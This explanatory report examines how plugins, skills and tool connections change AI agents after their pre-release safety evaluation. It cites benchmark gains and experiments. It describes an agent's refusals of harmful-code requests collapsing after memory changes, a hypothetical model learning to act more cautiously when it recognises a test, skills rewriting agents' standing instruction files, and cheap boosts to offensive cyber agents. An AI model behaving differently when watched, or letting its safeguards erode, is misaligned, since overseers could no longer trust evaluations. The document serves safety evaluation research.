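# Evaluating AI systems whose capabilities change after deployment through plugins

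## What an evaluation before release certifies, and what a plugin changes

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, running commands on a computer or sending an email. It works step by step until it finishes a task or gives up. Companies evaluate agents before release by giving them many tasks and recording what they can do and how often they do something they shouldn't. They use the results to decide whether to release an agent and with which safeguards. People also add to agents after release. A plugin is any package added this way that changes what the agent can do, such as a database connection, a new function, or a folder of instructions for a particular job.

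OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch reports a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a small software firm is using Codex a month later. An engineer has connected it to the customer database, and a colleague has given it a folder of instructions for putting the firm's website online. When someone asked whether it could make slide decks, the agent found a package for that in a public directory and installed it. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) are the same as on September 3, but neither OpenAI nor the firm has tested this combination of parts. How much can the firm infer from the simulation about the agent it now has?

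### The parts of an agent

A model only turns inputs into outputs. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects them, and an agent as a system that can interact with an environment. The software around the model is called the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness controls which tools the model can use, how much carries over from one request to the next, and what happens to the context as it fills up. The context, or context window, is the text the model can take into account at one time.

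A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as a search, a database query, or a shell command. A permission determines what a tool or plugin can access, such as whether it can write files or only read them. Memory is whatever the harness stores and later puts back into the model's context. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes how the agent program OpenClaw builds its prompt from plain text files. The harness inserts a file of standing instructions and a file about tools at every turn, and the standing instructions direct the agent to read its memory file and daily logs. Editing those files changes how the agent behaves.

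Put together, the model version, harness, plugins, permissions and stored memory make up the agent's configuration.

### How a plugin gets into a running agent

Many plugins reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tool servers. Before it existed, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, recount, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N custom integrations. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol reported in July 2026 that developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. An MCP server is a program, on the user's own machine or somewhere else, that offers tools in this standard form. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* works through an example, which goes roughly like this:

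1. The application that runs the agent opens a connection to each server that the user has configured.
2. It asks each server for a list of tools. The reply gives every tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. One tool in the example reports the current weather and takes a location and a choice of units.
3. The application merges the lists from all its servers into one registry, which the model can see.
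4. The model decides that a request calls for the weather tool and writes a call with "San Francisco" as the location. The application passes the call to the server.
5. The server runs the function and returns a line of text (68°F, partly cloudy), which goes into the context. The model carries on from there.

The description in step 2 is enough for the model to use, without retraining, a tool that did not exist when its training ended. The Model Context Protocol specification also allows a server's set of tools to change over time, and the list in the worked example counts as fresh for only five minutes. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it leaves the method to each application.

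Skills work differently. The Agent Skills standard defines a skill as a folder containing a file of instructions, to which the author can add scripts, templates and reference material. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and Li and colleagues count several dozen agent products that have since adopted it, including Codex. They describe three levels of loading. At startup, the harness puts only each installed skill's name and description into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. When a user mentions a PDF, for example, the model compares the request with those descriptions and, if one seems to fit, reads that skill's full instructions into the context. Those instructions may direct the model to read other files or run a script from the folder. When it runs a script, the script's output enters the context but its code does not.

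An agent can also search for skills itself before any of these steps. Vercel's *find-skills* is a skill for installing other skills, and skills.sh's *Find Skills* lists when to use it, including when a user asks "can you do X". If the user agrees, the agent runs an install command with an option that skips the confirmation prompts. An agent could have installed the slide-deck package in the Codex example this way.

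Li and colleagues distinguish the actions a skill declares from all the actions open to the agent, which include file operations, network calls and starting other programs. A user who installs a skill reads and approves only the declared actions. But the standard does not require the harness to hold the skill to its declaration, so unless the harness imposes its own limits, the user has in effect granted every action open to the agent. A skill's author can list the tools it may use, but Anthropic's Claude Code applies that list when it authorizes tool calls, while Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it, so the same skill can have different permissions in the two products.

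### Capability, propensity and affordance

Evaluators measure a system's capabilities, which are what it can do when it tries, and its propensities, which are what it tends to do under given conditions, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues combine the two into a "behavioral profile" and treat it separately from affordances, which are the tools, permissions and connections that let a system act on something in the world. For example, an agent needs a database connection to delete a customer table, but the connection doesn't make the agent more intelligent.

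One plugin can change a system's affordances, capabilities and propensities. The firm's website folder gives Codex access to a live server, which is an affordance. If the folder contains a procedure that the model would not have worked out unaided, it also adds capability. Experiments have measured such gains, which vary widely. If the folder's author wrote "do not stop to ask for confirmation", it also shifts a propensity, though probably nobody at the firm thought of that instruction as a safety setting.

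Capability findings often already specify what tools and access the model is assumed to have. OpenAI places Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. Such a finding should remain fairly accurate after release. If evaluators gave the model strong tools and worked hard to bring out its best performance, they have found roughly the upper limit of what it can do, and a later plugin matters only if it raises that limit. A refusal rate doesn't set a similar limit, because it is an average over the prompts and instructions that happened to be in the test, and a plugin adds new instructions.

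### A result describes a configuration

Every evaluation tests a model inside some harness, with a given set of tools and standing instructions. The result describes that configuration, and whether it also describes another is an empirical question.

The size of the effect is clearest where one model has two scores on the same test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that drops a model into unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra 62.7% in the organization's standard harness, where the model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a harness that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The second run was also cheaper, at $19,000 against $26,000. (Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, has since reached 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.)

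GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* blamed the harness, which threw away the model's reasoning and cut off older text. Neither happens when OpenAI deploys its models in ChatGPT and Codex. ARC Prize replied that it runs all models without provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. Both positions make sense, because ranking models requires a fixed harness, while finding out what a deployed agent can do requires the harness it is deployed with. The gap in scores came from the handling of memory and not from a plugin, so it doesn't show how much plugins add, but it does show that the weights alone don't determine a score.

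Safety results also depend on the configuration. In testing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat product, improved how the model handled harmful requests. Anthropic's system card for the previous generation describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk domains, while Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, does not. Classifiers screened every prompt to Fable 5, and in Anthropic's own apps a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged ones. The article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers consequently scored some of Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

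OpenAI's 54,000 tasks tested Astra in a simulation of OpenAI's internal Codex setup. The results are useful evidence about the firm's copy to the extent that the firm's setup resembles that one, and each plugin makes the two slightly less alike.

### Notation for an agent that changes

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write an agent as four parts:

$$\theta = (M, mem, T, W)$$

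Here $M$ is the model, $mem$ the memory, $T$ the tools and $W$ the workflow, meaning the order of steps and division of labor through which the agent gets work done. Plugins and their permissions go into $T$. (A skill sits a bit awkwardly there, since its scripts are tools while its instructions act more like memory. But they arrive and leave as one package, so it is simplest to count them together.)

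After task $i$ there is a record of what the agent did, $\tau_i$, and some feedback on it, $r_i$. An update rule $f$ turns the present state into the next:

$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i)$$

This covers agents that change through their own experience, which is what Shao and colleagues study. It leaves out the engineer who connects a database on a Tuesday afternoon, and the plugin author who rewrites a tool on a remote server. Those changes come from outside the agent, so the rule needs one more input, $u_i$, for whatever other people alter between one task and the next:

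$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i, u_i)$$

An evaluation before release measures $\theta_0$, but the firm is running $\theta_n$. Even if $M_n = M_0$, the old result applies to $\theta_n$ only if the differences in $mem$, $T$ and $W$ do not affect what the evaluators measured.

### Levels of continual learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems into four levels by where the change takes place. They describe a system as having an internal state $z_{s,t}$ after turn $t$ of session $s$, and drawing its answer to an input $x$ from a distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system, $z$ never changes, so the same input always has the same distribution of answers. At the other three levels, $z$ can change in different ways.

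| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | Model weights | Where plugins come in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | Untouched | None arrives after the test |
| In-context | Text in the context window | Until the session ends | Untouched | A tool's output; a skill's instructions once loaded |
| Storage-based | Files or another external store | Across sessions | Untouched | An installed skill; notes that a plugin saves |
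| Parameter-based | The weights, or the agent's own architecture | Across sessions | Usually changed | Not through ordinary installation |

Pacchiardi and colleagues list "agent skills" under storage-based learning. Connectors are harder to place, because their scheme counts tools and integrations as affordances, which are separate from the behavioral profile. They also exclude one-off fine-tuning by users and new versions from the developer, because these are not continuous, autonomous adaptation to experience. By the same reasoning, the scheme would cover a skill that the agent fetches for itself but not one that an engineer installs once, even if the files are identical. This distinction matters for forecasting, since an agent that picks its own plugins can add more of them, but it doesn't affect whether an earlier test result still holds.

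They criticize the current practice of testing a snapshot and assuming the results hold for the deployed system in most circumstances. Testing again after every adaptation would be ideal, but they consider that infeasible for systems that change often and differently for each user, so they propose testing whole trajectories of change.

### When an evaluation expires

Fazl Barez argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) that evaluations expire when models keep learning after release. Today's models, he writes, are trained, frozen, evaluated and deployed, in that order. A government institute tests model M and writes a report, and then the developer deploys M. The report is informative because people use the same model that the institute tested. If the model keeps learning from its users, it becomes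 M′, then M″, and the report describes a model that no longer exists.

Barez's example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its tests and then updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Users push back when it refuses something, usually with good reason, and it learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognize the style of an evaluation and behave more cautiously there. No attacker is involved. Continuous testing doesn't straightforwardly fix this, because the model also learns from the tests. Barez suggests some remedies, including limits on how far a system may drift before someone has to evaluate it again. He thinks this kind of learning is still some way off for frontier models.

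In a section headed "This Is Not RAG or Memory", Barez leaves out retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up documents and puts them into the model's context. He also leaves out remembered chats, because neither changes the model's weights. This matters to him because people can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Plugins don't change the weights either, so by his criterion they belong with memory, and the evaluation before release still holds.

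Experiments by Shao and colleagues contradict that conclusion. They took a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B and let it work through three rounds of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while it distilled its strategies into memory. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests for harmful code in the RedCode-Gen test. With the distilled strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and the remaining requests, about a quarter, were neither refused nor successful. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules brought refusals back up to only 66.9%. In another agent, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% after an automatic search for better coding performance changed its workflow, again with the same weights.

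These results cover two agents on one safety test, and neither change was a plugin. But the harness puts a skill's instructions into the context, as it did those distilled strategies, and the model acts on them. It would be surprising if a stranger's instructions were reliably more benign in their effects than an agent's own notes about fixing bugs. Plugins therefore raise the same doubt as learning about whether an old result still holds, even if the weights haven't changed.

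Barez has a better case on repair, since a user can uninstall a plugin. But removing a plugin from $T$ does not undo what it wrote into $mem$, so removal doesn't always restore the earlier state. Li and colleagues point out that a skill with file system access can alter the standing instruction files that many agents read at startup, and the alteration still affects sessions where the skill is never active.

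Plugin changes are easier to track than drifting weights. Barez asks whether a model that has learned from a million conversations is a new version, and finds no natural boundary. Installing or updating a plugin, by contrast, is a dated event that a harness can log and an evaluator can respond to. Changes on remote servers are harder to track, because the operator can change what a tool does without changing its name or description, and the user's own log won't show the change.

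## How much capability a plugin adds

A plugin is installed at a known time, so an evaluator can run the same tasks on the agent before and after installation. In a paired evaluation, the model, harness, tasks and scoring stay fixed and only the plugin changes, so the difference between the two scores estimates what the plugin adds. Comparing two unrelated published scores is much less reliable because the harnesses may differ, as they did for Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

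Most published paired evaluations test skills. An evaluator can remove and restore a skill's folder without affecting anything else, whereas testing a database connector requires a realistic database.

### Pass rates and normalized gain

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, collected 87 tasks of professional work, such as finding flood-prone river stations in US streamflow records or auditing the outside packages that a program relies on. They estimate that a human specialist would need between one and four hours for most of them and longer for about a third. Each task comes in a container, which is a sealed-off software environment with the data already inside. The procedure for one task is:

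1. The evaluators start a fresh container without any skills and give the agent its written instruction.
2. The agent works until it submits a result, and a script checks whether it passed.
3. The evaluators start another fresh container, which also holds a folder of skills that people have chosen for the task. The instruction is the same and never mentions the skills, so the agent has to notice for itself that they are useful.
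4. They run each condition three times, for each of 18 pairings of a model with a harness.

The total was 9,396 runs. The team rejected any skill that contained file names, constants or commands from a particular task, because it would give away the answer.

The simplest result is the gain in percentage points, but an agent that already passes most tasks has less room to gain. Normalized gain, which physics teachers devised to compare courses, divides the gain by the room that was left:

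$$g = \frac{\text{with} - \text{without}}{1 - \text{without}}$$

OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 46.8% of the time without skills and 66.5% with them. The gain is 19.7 points, and

$$g = \frac{0.665 - 0.468}{1 - 0.468} = \frac{0.197}{0.532} \approx 0.37$$

On balance, the skills turned 37% of Codex's failures into passes. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained more points (23.2, from a baseline of 26.9%), but its g is only 32% because it had more failures to begin with. Near the ceiling, g becomes misleading. An agent that goes from 98% to 99% has a g of 50%, but few people would call that a large gain in capability, so it is best to read g together with the gain in points.

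### What skills added on ordinary tasks

All 18 pairings improved. The mean pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points, and the mean g was 25.5%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained least (4.1 points) and GLM 5.1 gained most (25.7), both in the open-source harness OpenHands. MiniMax M2.7, one of the weakest models in the set, passed 34.9% with skills, slightly more than GLM 5.1 managed without them. (Skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered scores.)

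The harness made a large difference to the gain. Three of the models ran both in their developer's own harness and in OpenHands:

| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 31.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 19.1% |
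| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 28.7% |

Opus 4.7 scores almost the same in both harnesses without skills, but its scores differ by eight points when both harnesses have the same skills. An evaluator who tested only the agents without skills before release would have concluded that the choice of harness hardly mattered.

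The harness affects the gain partly by changing how often the agent opens the skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a relevant skill in 90% of its runs in Gemini CLI but only 54% in OpenHands. Opus 4.7, however, opened skills slightly more often in OpenHands and still gained less there, so the harness must also affect what the model does with a skill after reading it.

On 13 of the 87 tasks, the average pass rate fell when skills were available. The two largest falls, on an exam-scheduling task and a network-monitoring task, were 7.4 points each. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so a 7.4-point fall is a difference of about four runs, and some of the 13 falls are probably noise. But the run logs show some real causes. In some runs, the skill prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked. In others, the agent followed the skill instead of a better approach it would have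 taken on its own, or the skill led it to use specialized software it couldn't debug.

Tasks that came with more skills didn't gain more either. Those with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained 0.7. Because these are different tasks, other differences between them may explain the gaps, but the results are a reason to doubt that an agent's capability grows in proportion to the number of skills installed.

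The average of 16.6 points is probably too high for a typical installation, because the team kept only tasks that were significantly easier with skills and took the skills from the top quarter by quality. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 on the team's 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The slide-deck package that the firm's agent found in a public directory is more likely to resemble public skills in general. But the benchmark's selection is fairly realistic for someone who wants a particular capability and is willing to look for a good skill or write one. That case matters more for evaluators who worry about misuse.

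### Natural science and cybersecurity

The gains differ by a factor of three between domains. The last column is calculated from the two pass rates, so it can differ slightly from the average of the agents' individual g values.

| Domain | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 | 50% |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 | 31% |
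| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 | 27% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 | 21% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 | 18% |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 | 21% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 | 19% |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 | 18% |

Li, Liu and colleagues think skills help most with jobs that depend on specialized procedures that are rare in training data. Skills add less in software engineering and mathematics because training data covers those fields well.

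Natural science has the largest gain in the table and cybersecurity the third largest. This is worrying for safety evaluators because developers concentrate their dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, on biology and cybersecurity. If those tests showed the same gains, a model that scored well below a limit before release could exceed it after someone installed a few folders of text.

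The tasks behind the two figures are less alarming than their labels. The natural science tasks are mostly about earthquakes, rivers, lakes, planets and physics, and only a few touch on biology or medicine. In the flood task, agents without the skill mostly made up their own statistical thresholds and passed 1.9% of the time. With the skill, which named the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequency and explained how to fit it, they passed 68.5% of the time. The agents could already do the statistics but didn't know, or didn't think of, the field's convention.

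The cybersecurity figure comes from seven tasks, mainly defensive work such as repairing known flaws and detecting intrusions. Two of them, intrusion detection (up 81.5 points) and the audit of outside packages (up 59.3), account for the whole gain. Scores on the other five fell slightly overall. The benchmark's documentation advises treating results from domains with fewer than eight tasks as descriptive.

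*Skill∞* (2026), a paper mainly about optimizing skills automatically, provides a rough check from a second team. It compares results on 83 of the tasks with and without human-curated skills. Cybersecurity rose from 51.4% to 68.6%, about the same gain as before. Natural science rose from 50.0% to 67.1%, a gain of 17.1 points, well below the earlier 28.8. Both domains still gained more than the overall average of 10.9 points. It therefore seems fairly safe to say that good skills help with scientific and security work, but not to rely on the exact numbers.

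### Whether these gains carry over to dangerous-capability tests

The most direct evidence is from capture-the-flag exercises, a common test of offensive cyber capability in which a player must get past a system's security to find a hidden piece of text. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) re-analyzes 180 runs of an agent that already had its tools through MCP. The runs differed only in how much documentation the agent received, from about 600 tokens (small units of text) to 36,000. The paper treats these levels as equivalent to no skills, two intermediate kinds and comprehensive skills. The benefit of skills nearly vanished in these runs. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) reports that the conditions differed by 8.9 points with a p-value of 0.71, meaning that if the documentation had no effect, chance alone would produce a spread at least that large about 71% of the time.

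The proposed explanation is that the agent's tools returned immediate and precise feedback, so it could correct itself without a written procedure. The survey calls this proof that the value of skills falls as feedback improves, but the evidence is too weak to support that. If the 180 runs were split evenly, each condition had 45, and the difference between two conditions is uncertain by around 20 points either way. The study could therefore have missed an effect as large as the average in *SkillsBench*. The agents in that benchmark also worked in terminals that reported their errors, and they still gained a good deal from skills.

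A more plausible version of the explanation is that skills help most when an agent gets little feedback about whether it has succeeded. In an offensive cyber test, finding the hidden text confirms that the agent has finished. But an agent that fits the wrong distribution to river data gets a reasonable-looking answer and no error message, so a written procedure would help more there. If this explanation is right, skills should add less to offensive cyber tests than to scientific ones. They might add quite a lot in laboratory biology, where feedback is slow and a flawed plan can look fine on paper, but this is a guess, and evaluators haven't yet done the paired tests that would settle it.

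Existing biology tests don't show how much capability a plugin adds. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) argues that most earlier tests measured what a model knows or whether it refuses, and that even those that gave models biological tools didn't measure how much the tools increase dangerous capability. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes controlled studies that compared people who had internet access with people who also had a language model. An OpenAI study of GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild gain, which was not statistically significant, and a red-team exercise by the research organization RAND found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. These studies tested what an early model added to a person, so they don't show what a plugin adds to an agent.

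Plugins can also reinforce one another. *CTIFoundry* (2026) tested a skill and a set of tools, separately and together, on defensive analysis of cyber threats. The agent, running GPT-5.4, scored 0.610 with neither. The skill alone added 0.062 and the tools alone added 0.136, but together they added 0.219, slightly more than the sum. The excess is small and comes from one model. Still, an evaluator who tested each plugin separately and added up the gains would have slightly underestimated the combined effect, and underestimates are most harmful in tests for dangerous capabilities.

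### Improving a cyber agent on a small budget

Skills are only one way to improve an agent after release. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much an attacker could improve one without any outside knowledge, stronger model or new tool. They used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and tried five changes:

- letting the agent attempt each task several times;
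- letting it take more steps in each attempt;
- having the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure;
- training the model further on its own successful runs, of which there were only 33;
- having the model redesign the workflow through which it tackles tasks.

The budget was eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36. On a test set of 36 tasks from a security competition for high school students, the unmodified agent solved 58% on average. Rewriting prompts was the best use of the budget and raised that figure by more than 40%.

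The 40% is relative to the baseline, so it means a rise from 58% to at least 81%, or 23 percentage points. On the same scale, the average gain in *SkillsBench* would be 49%. The baseline is the chance of solving a task in one attempt, while the improved figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Wei and colleagues consider this comparison fair when an attacker can practice on a copy of the target and start over freely. If earlier attempts have lasting effects on the target, such as a locked account, the attacker gets one try and the possible gains are smaller.

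Cybersecurity suits this kind of improvement because success is easy to recognize. Written procedures may add little there for the same reason, since a cyber agent that can check its own results benefits more from extra attempts than from an expert's notes. A small gain from skills on capture-the-flag tasks would therefore be weak evidence that the agent's offensive capability is stable after release.

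None of the five changes is a plugin, and Wei and colleagues deliberately excluded outside help, which is what plugins provide. Their gain is best read as what one fairly small model could do on easy tasks with almost no money. It doesn't measure how much room for improvement remains in a much stronger model such as Astra.

### Earlier estimates

Researchers were trying to measure gains after training well before anyone had defined a skill. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of computation $C$, add an enhancement such as a web browser, and measure how well it now does. Then estimate the computation $C'$ that a model without the enhancement would need in training to do equally well. The compute-equivalent gain is

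$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" measures the gain from an enhancement as how many times more training computation would be needed for the same improvement. One of its examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, whose training had taken about 20 times as much computation, so its gain on those tests is more than 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and Epoch AI's summary of the work puts the typical range at 5 to 30.

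This unit lets readers compare a gain that looks small with the gain from a new generation of models. Because enhancements are inexpensive, many people can produce them. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from other researchers' published scores instead of running their own experiments, and those scores often allowed only a lower bound. They also caution that an enhancement usually helps in a narrow domain, whereas extra training helps almost everywhere. A calculator, for example, can improve arithmetic as much as a 20-fold increase in training computation would without improving legal work.

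In 2024 a team of evaluators measured such gains on agents built from GPT-4, using 195 tasks. OpenAI's own further training of the base model had raised the agent's success rate by 26 percentage points. The evaluators then put considerable effort into the software around the model, adding tools for browsing, editing files and reading images, and having a second model pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. These changes added only 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The evaluators tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise an agent's capability dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for that kind of work.

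The average gain from skills two years later is twice as large, even though developers have trained the newer models much harder for agent work. The most likely reason is that the evaluators added a different kind of help. The 2024 team gave GPT-4 general-purpose help, the kind that a developer will eventually build into its own product. A skill adds the working habits of one profession, and it is much less clear that the developer's training will cover those of every profession.

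### Whether stronger models gain less

If later models already have the information a skill provides, the gains should shrink and the problem might go away. But a stronger model is also better at finding a skill, following it and recovering when a step fails, which has the opposite effect.

*SkillsBench* seems to show both effects. Of its 18 pairings, the six with the highest scores without skills gain an average of 13.4 points, the middle six 19.2 and the lowest six 17.2. The three groups' normalized gains are close together, at 25%, 29% and 23% respectively. The strongest agents gain fewer points mainly because they have fewer failures left to fix.

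Other comparisons point in different directions:

- In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), a GPT model that started ahead of a Qwen model also gained between 3.45 and 8.43 points more from the same skills, in all three harnesses.
- On the finance tasks of *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), GPT-4.1 had a much lower starting score than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.330 against 0.534) and gained over three times as much. Technical faults affected some of the other models, and the paper draws no conclusion about which model benefits most.
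- Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, ran seven models on 607 tasks, including GPT-5.6-luna and Claude Opus 5. Every model gained a little, with no clear pattern by strength.

The last of these papers also reports results on 103 tasks that Yang and colleagues selected because stronger models gained more on them. Frontier models gained 29.2 points on these tasks and weak models gained 1.2, but because of the selection, these figures are weak evidence about skills in general. The results are more useful for explaining why weak models fail. In 86% of weak models' failed runs on these tasks, the model violated a requirement that the skill stated explicitly.

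The scoring method can also make skills seem to help strong models much more than weak ones when there is hardly any difference. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SkillForgeBench*, tested eight models on 842 tasks, each with a list of criteria. If a task counts as passed only when the agent meets every criterion, skills raised the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 by 19.2 points (from 21.7% to 40.9%) and that of the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.8. The researchers read this as evidence that strong models make better use of skills. If the score is instead the share of criteria met, Opus gained 5.9 points and Haiku 5.7.

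Most of the divergence comes from multiplying the pass rates for each criterion. The tasks have nearly eight such criteria on average. If there were exactly eight and they were independent, Opus's improvement from 79.8% to 85.7% on each would raise its success rate on whole tasks from 16% to 29%. Haiku's improvement from 64.3% to 70.0% on each would raise its rate from 3% to 6%. An equal improvement per step therefore gives the stronger model a much larger improvement in finished tasks. This matters for dangerous-capability tests because a serious attack also has many steps, all of which have to work. A skill that makes each step slightly more reliable could add little to a weak model's chance of finishing and a lot to a strong one's.

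A skill may also change how an agent works more than what it can do. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues at Tessl, a company that runs a registry of skills, tested 19 configurations with about 500 public skills and 1,000 tasks generated from them. Overall scores rose by 5.5 to 22 points with the skills, and smaller models tended to gain more than larger ones from the same developer, although the weakest model tested gained the least. Opus 4.8 reached its goal nearly as well without the skill (93.3 out of 100) as with it (97.5), but its score for following the skill's conventions rose from 59.8 to 88.0. Some of that rise is built into the method, because the agent could hardly have followed conventions it had never seen. The rest is mostly a shift in propensity, which a benchmark that counts only finished tasks would miss.

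A model trained on skills still seems to benefit from being given them. *SkillGym* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on work derived from human-written skills. In the Claude Code harness, the trained model scored 26.8% on the SkillsBench tasks without skills, higher than the original model's 23.3% with them. With skills, the trained model scored 51.5%, a gain of about 25 points, compared with 11 for the original.

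Few paired results exist for the strongest models of late 2026. *ScienceCUA* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on operating six scientific software applications. A library of skills and reference material raised its success rate from 75.19% to 77.30%, a g of 8.5%. That is well below the average in *SkillsBench*, even after allowing for the higher starting point. The result fits the view that the strongest models gain less, but it covers only one model using one library on one kind of task. *FinSkillBench* (2026) warns that any measured gain depends on the starting scores a particular harness produces, and recommends reporting gains separately for tasks with low and high starting scores.

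Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed *SkillBuffBench* to separate these influences. The experiment runs eleven models, including Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, in each of four harnesses, with memory on and off. Each agent works without skills, then with a skill picked by a person, and then with a whole library of skills to choose from. The difference between the last two conditions shows how much performance an agent loses when it has to find the right skill itself, as the firm's copy of Codex does. By November 2026 the team had published the design and the first four tasks, and the runs were still in progress.

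## Agents that find or write their own tools

The firm's copy of Codex found its slide-deck package by searching a public directory. If the search had found nothing, the agent could have written the package itself. Either way, the agent changes its own configuration, often mid-task and without anyone at the firm deciding on the change. Searching can add only what somebody has already published. The agent can go beyond that by writing its own tools, but it has to get the knowledge from somewhere, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how often it succeeds.

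### Searching a library

Li, Tagkopoulos and Tagkopoulos (2026), in *SkillFlow*, built a search system over about 35,000 skills that people had published on the code-sharing site GitHub. When an agent gets a task, the system works through these steps:

1. A small language model turns the task description into five search queries, covering for example the subject, the programming language and the software libraries involved.
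2. The system compares the queries with every skill's description and keeps the 1,000 skills closest in meaning.
3. A second model reads the first 512 characters of each of those skills and keeps 100. A third, slower model reads up to 4,096 characters and keeps 10.
4. The small language model picks up to five that look relevant.
5. The agent receives these skills and decides whether to use them.

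Every step in this loop selects skills for relevance, and nobody tests a skill by running it before the agent relies on it. SkillFlow fetches skills for one task at a time, whereas a skill that an agent installs with Vercel's find-skills remains available in later sessions.

On 65 tasks from SkillsBench, Codex running GPT-5 mini passed 9.2% of the time without skills, 16.4% with the skills that SkillFlow retrieved, and 19.5% with the benchmark's own skills for each task. Retrieval therefore achieved about 70% of the gain from the benchmark's own skills. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, retrieved skills raised the pass rate from 6.7% to 17.4%, about 45% of the gain from the benchmark's own skills.

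The library held suitable skills because the researchers had added the benchmark's 229 skills to the 35,000. SkillFlow found 62% of them. The GPT-5 mini agent scored 9.7% with Vercel's search service, whose index didn't include those skills. The researchers also tested the agent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that comes without matching skills. The agent used retrieved skills on 70% of these tasks and scored 31.8%, compared with 34.8% without skills, but the difference is not statistically significant.

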